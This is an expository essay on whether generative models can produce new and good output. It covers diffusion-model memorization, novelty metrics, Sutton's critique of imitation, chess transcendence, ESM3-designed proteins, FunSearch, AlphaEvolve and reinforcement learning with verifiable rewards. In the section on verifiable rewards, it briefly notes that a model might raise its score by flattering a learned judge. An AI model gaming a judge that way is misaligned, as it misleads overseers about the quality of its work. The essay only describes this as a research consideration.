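If ten training images each divide into four patches, and the model fills in each patch independently, locality alone lets each position take its patch from any of the ten images. This gives $10^4$, or 10,000, mosaics, only ten of which are training images. Adding equivariance lets each position take any of the 40 patches, which raises the number to $40^4$, or 2.56 million.

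Real patches overlap, so neighbouring ones must be consistent with each other. In a finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli's simplest case has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of three by three pixels. Each pixel in a finished picture therefore has the majority colour of the patch around it. Black and white stripes meet this condition if each stripe is at least two pixels wide, although neither training image has stripes.

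To test the theory, they gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks and compared the results. They fitted only the patch size, which shrinks during generation. They used four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothes, photographs of objects and animals, and faces. For the best network on each collection, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 means a perfect prediction. Across architectures, the median ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

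The theory also explains a well-known flaw. Trained networks produced images of trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula predicted the same mistakes when given the same noise. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has.

Many image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other and so break the assumption of locality. For one such network, the unchanged formula predicted the outputs with a median $r^2$ of about 0.77 on 100 images. A formula that only copies training images reached 0.48 on the same set, so some of the agreement probably comes from the broad layout that the starting noise suggests. In the largest group of cases, the network's picture looked like the predicted mosaic with a coherent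 object carved out of it. Nobody yet has an equally exact theory of how attention does this.

A network that can only match patches can therefore generate endless new images, which are novel in Boden's combinational sense. The agreement between neighbouring patches supplies some of the intelligible connection that Boden asked for, but not enough to ensure the right number of legs.

### Stopping early and running out of room

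Locality can't be the whole explanation, because networks whose view covers the whole picture can copy. Marion and Wu trained networks of this kind on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. As training continued, the networks went from producing new images to producing near-copies. The training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of photographs, as in earlier studies. If this holds at larger scales, a model with a billion training images would need about 490,000 times as many steps to start copying as a model with 2,048, and developers stop training long before that.

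Marion and Wu think the question of why large diffusion models don't copy is largely resolved, and that the open question is what a model learns before it starts copying. Larger networks began to copy sooner, but they also made better images beforehand, so quality doesn't simply depend on having too little capacity to memorise. Standard measures of image quality didn't distinguish the two phases. By those measures, the generated images stayed about as close to the test photographs as to the training photographs, even after the model had started copying.

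Buchanan and colleagues studied how a model's capacity affects copying, using artificial data drawn from a mixture of bell curves. They compared the training loss of two idealised models, one that has learned the true mixture and one that stores as many training examples as its size allows. They hypothesised that a real model, once trained, behaves like whichever of the two has the lower loss. The size at which the storing model's loss drops below the other's closely predicted the size at which trained models began to copy.

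In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) describes models trained on points on a circle. A model with two training points reproduces those two points. With nine, it also repeatedly generates a few points that aren't in the data, which Pham calls spurious. With 1,000, it generates points all the way round the circle, having picked up the circle's shape, which no single training point contains. This is a small example of the regularities beyond the training examples that the sceptics' opponents describe. Image models go through the same three stages as the training set grows, and larger models need more images before they stop copying.

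### Models copy the most typical images first

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) uses artificial grammars to analyse how diffusion models learn data that, like real images and sentences, has parts within parts. The models make new examples by combining features they have learned. The number of training examples they need grows only polynomially with the size of each example, so they need far fewer than if they had to see every combination.

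In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of grammar to find out which examples a model copies first. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings from a grammar that allows about 6.4 billion, and made some of its rules more common than others. The models copied strings made of common pieces first. Studies of classifiers had found that unusual examples are memorized first, as one might expect, because these contribute most of the remaining loss once a model has learned the general pattern. No string appeared in the diffusion models' training data twice, so removing duplicates doesn't prevent copying.

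The result was the same with 10,000 photographs of celebrities. Faces with common combinations of attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, appeared as copies earlier in training than unusual faces did.

A model can also copy pieces before it copies anything whole. To measure this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues estimate

$$\lambda = \frac{P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{fair}}}{1 - P_{\text{fair}}}$$

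where $P_{\text{model}}$ is the share of the model's fragments that occur in the training data, and $P_{\text{fair}}$ is the share that would occur there if the model followed the grammar without copying. Suppose the training data contain 30% of all valid fragments of some type, and 44% of the model's fragments are among them. Then $\lambda = 0.14/0.70 = 0.2$, as if the model copied one fragment in five and generated the others fairly. In the experiments, $\lambda$ rose before the models had copied any complete string.

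Around this point the models also overproduced the most common features, a drift that the researchers call "slop". Smaller models stayed in this phase longer. Stopping training when the test loss starts to rise usually avoids it, but the margin can be narrow. A model in this phase may produce outputs that are all new but less varied than its training data. The researchers leave open whether models that predict the next word behave the same way. Several earlier studies found that rare texts were over-represented among those that language models had memorised.

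### How often language models copy text

The proof about the perfect copier applies only partly to language models. Without a prompt, a model with the lowest possible training loss would reproduce whole training documents, each as often as it occurs in the data. But if the prompt is text that isn't in the training data, the loss doesn't determine how the model should continue it.

Measurements from June 2026 fit this reasoning. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) generated 200,000 texts of up to 256 tokens and searched for each one in the model's full training data. They used three base models whose training data are public: the 7-billion-parameter Comma, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish data, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They checked the Danish version against its English and Danish data separately,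 so the table gives the range across four comparisons.

| Prompt | Texts with at least 50 tokens in a row from the training data (%) |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9 |
| A sentence close in subject to the training data | 1.4–2.8 |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6 |
| None | 1.9–41.4 |

The threshold of 50 tokens matters because short matches happen by chance. The researchers had filtered their first two sets of prompts to remove every sentence that occurred in the training data. Even so, these prompts shared an average of 6.5 to 8 consecutive tokens with the data, and in one case 49.

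Olmo 3 accounts for the 41.4%. Of the 100 Olmo 3 matches that Barmina and colleagues examined, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Comma mostly reproduced software licences, code and page templates. Such texts typically occur many times in the training data, but repetition doesn't explain every match. Of the texts Comma generated without a prompt, 6.6% contained a long match to a passage that occurs only once in the training data.

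So these models rarely copy at length when prompted with an ordinary sentence, but the chance of a long match grows with repeated attempts. When the researchers generated ten texts from each everyday sentence, between 3.3% and 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long match. They didn't test chatbots, whose further training could change the rate in either direction. Their search also can't find paraphrases, so a research idea that a model took from a paper and reworded would pass as original.

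Developers can reduce verbatim copying without giving up next-token prediction. *Apertus* (2025) describes two language models trained with a modified loss that leaves out selected tokens, so the models are never trained to predict every token in a long passage. The developers planted passages from old books in the training data, some up to 128 times. The models reproduced these no better than passages they had never trained on.

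Some newer language models use diffusion, restoring a whole corrupted text instead of writing from left to right. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) replaced some words in sentences with random ones and measured how many of the original words the models restored. Models trained on little data restored sentences they had trained on but failed on others. As the training data grew, the success rates for trained and unseen sentences converged. At that point, restoring a sentence correctly no longer shows that it was in the training data.

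### New word sequences are not the same as new ideas

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that don't occur in the training data. For a text of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{novelty}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of its } n\text{-grams that occur in the training data}}{L - n + 1}$$

The result depends heavily on $n$, the number of words in each sequence. Almost all individual words already appear in the training data, while almost every 50-word sequence is new unless the model has copied it.

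The measure also doesn't show whether ideas are new. If someone replaces every tenth word on a page of a novel with a synonym, every sequence of ten words will include a replacement, so the 10-gram novelty will be close to 100%, although the page contains no new idea. Conversely, a new finding can score low if it is stated in stock phrases, as the discovery of halicin's effect would be in the sentence "This compound stops the bacteria from growing."

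*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checked n-gram novelty against the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from *The New Yorker* and 50 that two earlier Olmo models had written from summaries of those passages, along with a few by newer models. They gave 8,618 ratings of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The researchers scored each expression's n-gram novelty by how improbable its wording was, given the word sequences in the Olmo training data.

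An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty score of an expression's wording roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call it creative. About 91% of the ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions were still not "creative", but the writers found only 7% of all the expressions original, so most would have failed however the researchers had picked them. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty scores, which is stronger evidence that novel wording and creativity are different things. One of these expressions was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story.

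In the Olmo models' passages, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, but the human passages showed no such effect. One novel expression, from a passage by the newer model GPT-5, was "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The odds of producing a creative expression were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human writers, but each model wrote only five passages, and both are now well over a year old.

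Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people rate 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 by five language models. The Creativity Index, a score based largely on n-gram novelty, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's creativity ratings. On average, people rated the models' stories 3.27 out of 5 and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be chance. The human writers were hobbyists, which may be why the models did better here than against writers from *The New Yorker*.

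One way to improve the measure is to include quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines n-gram originality $o$ with a quality score $q$ in a harmonic mean, $2oq/(o+q)$. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. Gibberish therefore scores low, but a reworded copy of a good text would still score well. The quality score also comes from another language model, and such judges can be badly biased. Tutone and colleagues found that theirs gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity.

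A better test is to ask for something that wasn't in the training data and check whether the result is right. Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçi (2017), in *Out-of-Class Novelty Generation*, kept whole classes of objects out of the training images and found some models that could generate objects from the missing classes. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a similar test using tasks in invented languages. The researchers searched eight large training collections and found neither the distinctive prompts nor the answers. For two tasks, they also showed that the word sequences in those collections didn't predict the right answer.

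The correct answers in that test are better evidence of ability than any count of unseen phrases, because new output produced at random would almost never be correct. Models certainly recombine what they have learned into things that nobody wrote or drew before, but neither the training loss nor a search of the training data shows whether a particular combination is good.

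## Can a model that only imitates produce something both new and good?

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton thinks that a model trained only on examples can't produce anything both new and good, except by luck. He made this argument in a June 2026 speech, which The Decoder covered in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Several researchers have replied, and experiments on chess, invented facts and proteins provide evidence about who is right.

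### Sutton's argument

Training makes a model's outputs resemble its examples. Sutton says a good output usually owes its quality to the text or images the model learned from. A truly new output goes beyond that material, and people call it a hallucination if the question was factual. Sutton compares the model's work to the manuscript in an old researchers' joke, whose good parts and new parts never overlap. An imitating model can mimic good things or produce new things at random, but it has no way to evaluate which of the new things are good.

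On this view, a system that makes discoveries has to generate different options (variation), test them (evaluation) and keep building on the ones that pass (selective retention). Sutton finds these three steps in evolution, the scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning. A language model generates plenty of options but doesn't test them while it runs. It may produce a valuable idea, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost".

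Sutton's criticism applies only to models that run without such a test. He credits the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with "true creativity and true discovery", because a win, a valid proof or a successful program run shows which attempts worked. A person who picks the best of several generated images also provides a test. Sutton still considers imitation useful for some tasks, such as writing summaries, which shouldn't contain new facts.

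Even if untested ideas get lost, good ones aren't necessarily rare. If a model wrote a correct new proof and somebody deleted the file unread, the model would still have produced something new and good. To show that this happens only by luck, Sutton must assume that whatever is new in an output came from chance, and that is false in simple cases. At a temperature close to zero, a language model makes almost no random choices, yet it can correctly answer an addition problem that isn't in its training data. The answer is new to the model, and it is correct because the model generalised. It is harder to say whether generalisation can produce anything more interesting than sums.

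### Blind variation

The three steps go back to 1960, when the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention. Alexander Bain had already published a similar theory in 1855, before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, according to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022).

A variation is "blind" to the extent that the thinker doesn't know in advance whether it will work. It doesn't have to be random, although Simonton once equated blindness with randomness and drew a lot of criticism for it. Someone who has forgotten the code of a bicycle lock and tries 000, 001, 002 and so on is searching blindly but not randomly. Campbell's theory therefore doesn't support the idea that novelty has to come from randomness.

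Simonton scores the creativity of an idea, as its creator would judge it, with the formula

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

where $p$ is the initial probability of having the idea, $u$ is how useful it turned out to be, and $v$ is how much the creator already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with $p = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$ scores about 0.41. If the creator was certain that the idea would work, $v$ is 1 and the score is zero, however original and useful the idea was.

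The conclusion that highly creative ideas need testing follows only because the formula counts surprise as part of creativity. The formula also has an odd consequence. If two scientists have the same original idea, and one sees at once that it is right while the other only hopes it is, the one who hopes gets the higher score.

Many opponents of the theory say that creative people don't search blindly, because their knowledge guides them. *The Principle of Blind Variation* answers that this knowledge came from earlier trial and error, after which people remembered what had worked. That answer is awkward for Sutton, because a language model also starts from the results of people's trial and error.

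### Evaluation before the model runs

Yoav Goldberg, who studies natural language processing at Bar-Ilan University, replied to Sutton that evaluation during training shapes what a model generates later. He also pointed out that AlphaFold, which Sutton lists among the systems that can make discoveries, learned the same way as the models Sutton dismisses.

The AlphaFold example is a problem for Sutton. No experiment checks AlphaFold's predictions while it runs, so either AlphaFold makes no discoveries or a system can make discoveries using what it learned in earlier training.

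It is less clear how much pretraining involves evaluation. The loss doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, but most published texts have already been heavily selected. Authors throw away drafts, editors reject papers, and readers share what they find useful. A model that predicts such texts well has learned something about which ideas tend to succeed. This should make its new ideas better than random ones, but it doesn't show whether any particular idea is right.

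François Fleuret, another machine-learning researcher, replied that the distribution a language model learns comes from people who had new ideas. Suppose one physics paper in a million contains a major new idea. A model that perfectly matched the pattern behind physics papers, without just storing the papers, would write such a paper about once in a million attempts.

However, training barely penalizes a model for getting this wrong. If the model produced such papers a thousand times too rarely, its average loss per paper would rise by only about 0.000006. Papers also report events outside the text, and a perfect imitator of laboratory reports would describe experiments that never took place. Fleuret's reply is strongest in fields like mathematics, where the argument on the page is all the evidence a reader needs.

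### Could a model from 1633 have sided with Galileo?

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that an AI system's beliefs can only reflect the weight of the existing data it learned from. People, however, can hold a theory that goes against the existing evidence and then collect new data to test it.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought flying machines were impossible. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's attempts failed, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. They had broken the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, which showed them what experiments to run. Anyone who followed only the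 existing evidence would have given up.

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Nearly all those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so they expect the model to label Galileo's view delusional. They think it would sooner endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomer of the previous generation. In their view, such a model could produce new knowledge only through "random flukes".

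This exaggerates the importance of frequency. The loss scores each prediction in its context, so a model given the opening of a Copernican treatise scores best by continuing it in Copernican terms, however rare such treatises are. The imagined model could therefore argue either side. Copernicus's book had also been in print for 90 years by 1633, so the example is about judging a known idea, not having a new one. Most educated people of the time would have judged it as the model would.

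*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk, uses Brahe to argue the opposite. Suppose a model trained on texts up to 1601 has to predict the positions of Mars that Brahe wrote in his journal. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion, but a model that did would predict his entries better, and training would strengthen whatever parts of the network helped. Predicting what people write can therefore require knowing more than they do, because people record things they can't explain.

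According to the page, models trained on orbits had failed to learn Newton's mechanics. The later networks that succeeded needed help from people who already knew the law, so a suitable loss doesn't guarantee that a model will discover such a law.

The flight example is harder to answer because the Wright brothers needed measurements that nobody had made, whereas the positions of Mars were already in the journal. A model that only writes text can propose an experiment but can't run it. But Felin and Holweg admit they chose a stubborn belief that turned out to be right. Many other inventors were just as stubborn and wrong, and it took test flights to show who was right. The history of flight therefore supports Sutton's point about evaluation better than it supports a basic difference between human and machine thought.

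Felin and Holweg also wrote that language models don't reason and only repeat words associated with reasoning, though they said future systems might be different. Their claim about reasoning is out of date, because AI systems have since done original mathematical work.

### Does imitation lead to clichés?

A weaker objection is that imitation makes a model's output conventional. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that next-token training rewards a model for predicting frequent continuations, which makes an innovative style unlikely. They expect the content to be conventional too, because simple emotions such as love and nostalgia are more common in the training text than complicated ones.

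To test whether readers notice, they took ten winning stories from a competition for very short fiction and had GPT-4o write a new story from a one-sentence summary of each. In the main study, 101 readers compared the pairs without knowing who had written what, and they called GPT-4o's story kitschier 59.5% of the time. The figure was 85.1% among readers who took "kitsch" to mean sentimental or manipulative, and 31.8% among those who took it to mean bad art. Readers generally enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more.

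The study suggests that a chatbot from 2024 wrote sentimental stories, but it doesn't show that next-token training was the cause. That training teaches a model to match the whole distribution of its training text, rather than always choose the most common continuation. If one writer in a hundred would finish a certain sentence in a strange way, the loss is lowest when the model gives strange endings a probability of 1%, and at a temperature of 1 it will write them about that often. Conventional output may come more from what developers do afterwards. Low temperatures make unlikely words rarer, some sampling methods rule them out, and reinforcement learning from people's ratings favours whatever most people like.

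*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with training a model to be original. Rewarding the model for a creative answer makes it more likely to give that answer again, which makes the answer less creative. The paper's solution is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write a short text that goes into the prompt. The second model earns a reward when the answers are good, varied and unlike the ones the first model usually gives.

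Out of 64 answers per prompt, an average of 22.8 were good, unlike the usual ones and different from each other. Two methods that trained the answering model directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6. The short texts also worked on four other companies' models that weren't used in the training, which gave at least 4.5 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality. The models could evidently already produce far more good, unusual answers than they normally do. But "new" here only means new for the model, and another model scored the quality.

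### How a chess model beat the players it learned from

A low temperature makes a model more conventional, but it can also make it better than anyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data. If $R(f)$ is the average score of $f$, the experts are $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and the model is $\hat f$, transcendence means

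$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

This looks impossible at first. If each expert supplies an equal share of the examples for every kind of input, the model with the lowest loss gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that only imitates a group of experts never beats the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its score is the average of the experts' scores.

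It can at lower temperatures. Suppose that in every chess position, three out of five players find the best move and the other two make two different mistakes. The players who make mistakes vary from one position to the next, so each player is right 60% of the time. The model learns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and at a temperature of 1 it is also right 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, and divides them by their total of 0.44. The results are 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, so the model is now right more often than any of the five players. At a temperature close to zero, it practically always plays the best move, because that is the move most of the players chose.

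Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks of 50 million parameters, each trained only on written records of games on the website Lichess by players up to a certain rating. Nobody gave the networks the rules or showed them a board. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to ratings of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network limited to 1,000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

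The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too similar, and they did find less variety in the positions they could compare. Voting only helps when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the model's chance of playing the best move from 40% to 31%. A low temperature would likewise have made the imagined model of 1633 even more likely to output that the Sun goes round the Earth.

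So an imitator's output can be better than that of every source. The result is weaker evidence of novelty. Most positions in the middle of a chess game are unique, so the network was playing well in situations that weren't in its data. But its good moves were mostly ones that ordinary players often find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't have devised.

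### Answers that none of the sources knew

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), looked for other ways a model could outdo its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues made up many facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, voting worked so well that a model trained on text from 100 experts, who each had only 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

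Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. If a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor has the opposite scores, each gets 60% on an even mix of questions. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal texts and the doctor 80% of the medical ones, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 gets 78% ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$). The earlier proof doesn't apply, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every subject. In the experiments, models trained on enough specialists answered almost everything correctly, even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts.

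Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert might know which town a woman was born in, and another which river runs through that town, but neither could name the river in her birthplace. The model had trained on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step answers that a single expert could have given. It got 34% of the new questions right, while guessing based on which names tend to go together would get 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the town, it got more than 60% right.

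These answers were correct, and none of the sources contained them. They are modest examples of what Boden calls combinational novelty, and the model produced them without anyone checking its output. A real literature contains many facts that nobody has combined, so the same ability could be valuable on a larger scale. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", so it can't show whether imitation could produce an ability that none of the experts had.

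### The glowing proteins of ESM3

Proteins are a more realistic test, because a laboratory can check whether a new one works. EvolutionaryScale trained its model ESM3 by masked prediction on the sequences, structures and described functions of billions of proteins. The company's researchers then used it to design a green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow.

Such a protein has to fold into a barrel and then form a light-emitting group out of its own atoms, and a few random mutations can stop it from glowing. There are about $10^{298}$ possible sequences of 229 amino acids, so random guessing would practically never find one that works. The researchers gave ESM3 six important amino acids and the structure of a small region at the protein's core, and the model filled in the rest.

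*Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports that about 17 of the 88 designs made in the laboratory, or 19%, glowed measurably. At that rate, any one design would probably fail, but ten independent designs would include at least one success about 88% of the time.

The 19% can't all be credited to the generator. The 88 designs came from a pool of tens of thousands that software had filtered and ranked, and the six amino acids came from natural proteins. The researchers also deliberately included designs close to known proteins, and several of these were about as bright as natural ones. The most original success, B8, shared only 57% of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein and was about 50 times dimmer than natural ones. Without a plate of unfiltered designs for comparison, nobody can say exactly how much of the quality came from ESM3 and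 how much from the filtering.

Laboratory selection mattered more in the second round. The researchers gave ESM3 the sequence of B8 as a starting point, tested another plate of designs and found several that were about as bright as natural proteins. The brightest, esmGFP, differs from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions. EvolutionaryScale estimates that natural evolution would take more than 500 million years to produce a difference that large.

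That figure measures how far the sequence has changed, but the function is old. People supplied the parts that produce the light, and *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* notes that ESM models are often biased towards known families of proteins. esmGFP is exploratory in Boden's terms, but it is still both new and good, and 17 successes out of 88 are far too many to be luck. Sutton's point about evaluation is better supported, because only a laboratory test showed which 17 worked.

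## What changes when outputs are tested and the model learns from the results?

In the ESM3 project, researchers found a dim glowing protein through laboratory tests and used it as the starting point for a brighter one. If a program can do the testing, a computer can repeat this process thousands of times. The test results can also be used to adjust the model's parameters so that it produces good outputs more often.

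AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict strong human players' moves through supervised learning. Then it played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves from won games more likely. During a match, it also searched by trying out promising moves, following the likely replies and estimating who would win.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators took it for a mistake. According to DeepMind, the program estimated that a human would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played move 37, and lowering its sampling temperature would have made the move even rarer. AlphaGo played it because self-play and search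 had provided evidence that the move was good.

### Search with a model that doesn't learn

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that adds search to a language model without changing the model's parameters.

One of its problems was to find large cap sets. Take lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of such lists in which no three different ones add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For $n = 2$, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and no larger one exists. For $n = 8$ there are 6,561 lists, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be. FunSearch works on the problem as follows:

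1. People write an evaluator that checks and counts a cap set. They also write a skeleton program that adds lists one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. Only the function that sets the priorities is left open, and it starts out giving every list the same priority.
2. The software picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring short and high-scoring ones, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
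3. The language model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs it. The software discards versions that crash, take too long or give invalid results, stores the others with their scores, and returns to step 2.

The software evolves several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck on one mediocre idea. Every four hours, it clears out the worse half of the populations and restarts each one with a top program from a surviving population.

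FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for $n = 8$, where the previous record was 496. The results took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs on this problem reached 512. The model can't have copied the answer, because nobody had found a cap set that large.

The model's share of the credit is less clear. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, working programs with an occasional interesting idea. On a related problem, the researchers also contributed by reading one of the discovered programs, noticing a symmetry in it and restricting the search to symmetric solutions. FunSearch alone had reached a lower bound of 2.2184 on a quantity that describes how fast cap sets grow, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. The known upper bound is 2.756.

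*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) presents a successor to FunSearch that edits whole files of code instead of one short function. Its language models receive earlier programs with their scores and propose changes to particular lines, and the evaluator can test each new program on easy cases before harder ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch. It also works better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. These differences suggest that AlphaEvolve's models contribute more than random variation.

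AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a 48-multiplication method for matrices with complex entries. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes that led to AlphaEvolve's faster matrix methods took 15 successive edits, called mutations.

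Keeping each improvement greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to make a discovery. Suppose a discovery needs 15 successive improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one. The chance of getting all 15 right in a single attempt is $0.01^{15}$, or one in $10^{30}$. If an evaluator recognises each improvement and the software builds on it, the expected number of attempts is only $15 \times 100 = 1{,}500$. This calculation assumes that every step scores better than the one before, which is often false. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection, and the loop contains all three steps that Sutton considers necessary for discovery.

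Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the results matter much. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so AlphaEvolve's method could need anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications on matrices of real numbers. The system also found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The previous record was 592, and the upper bound is 868. Davis, a computer scientist rather than a mathematician, found the theory behind the earlier record more interesting. These objections don't make the results any less new. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known constructions in about 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems and matched them in about 75%.

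Writing the evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions.

### Training on checked answers

FunSearch's language model does not get better at making discoveries after it has made one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by contrast, uses the test results to change the model itself. "Verifiable" means a program computes the score. Verma points out that such a program gives the same score every time using almost no resources, and that a model can't raise its score through flattery, as it might with a learned judge.

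A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try each problem several times. If attempt $i$ gets the reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two out of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model never sees a worked solution by anyone else.

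### New abilities, or old ones made more likely?

Reinforcement learning clearly improves scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

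$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, then 1,024 attempts include a correct one about 64% of the time, since $1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$. A model that fails a problem on almost every attempt may therefore still be able to solve it.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success on one attempt has risen from 3% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it would almost always have solved both before training, and now it solves only the first.

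Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Because wrong reasoning can lead to the right number by luck, the researchers read the starting model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 problems.

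"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the abilities of the model it starts from. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than before, however many attempts it was allowed. Through this imitation, the small model learned methods that the stronger model already had.

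*ProRL* (2025), an Nvidia study, trained a small model for much longer and reported that the model learned to solve some problems the starting model couldn't solve even with many attempts. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains appeared on tasks where the starting model did poorly, specifically puzzles made of letters on a grid.

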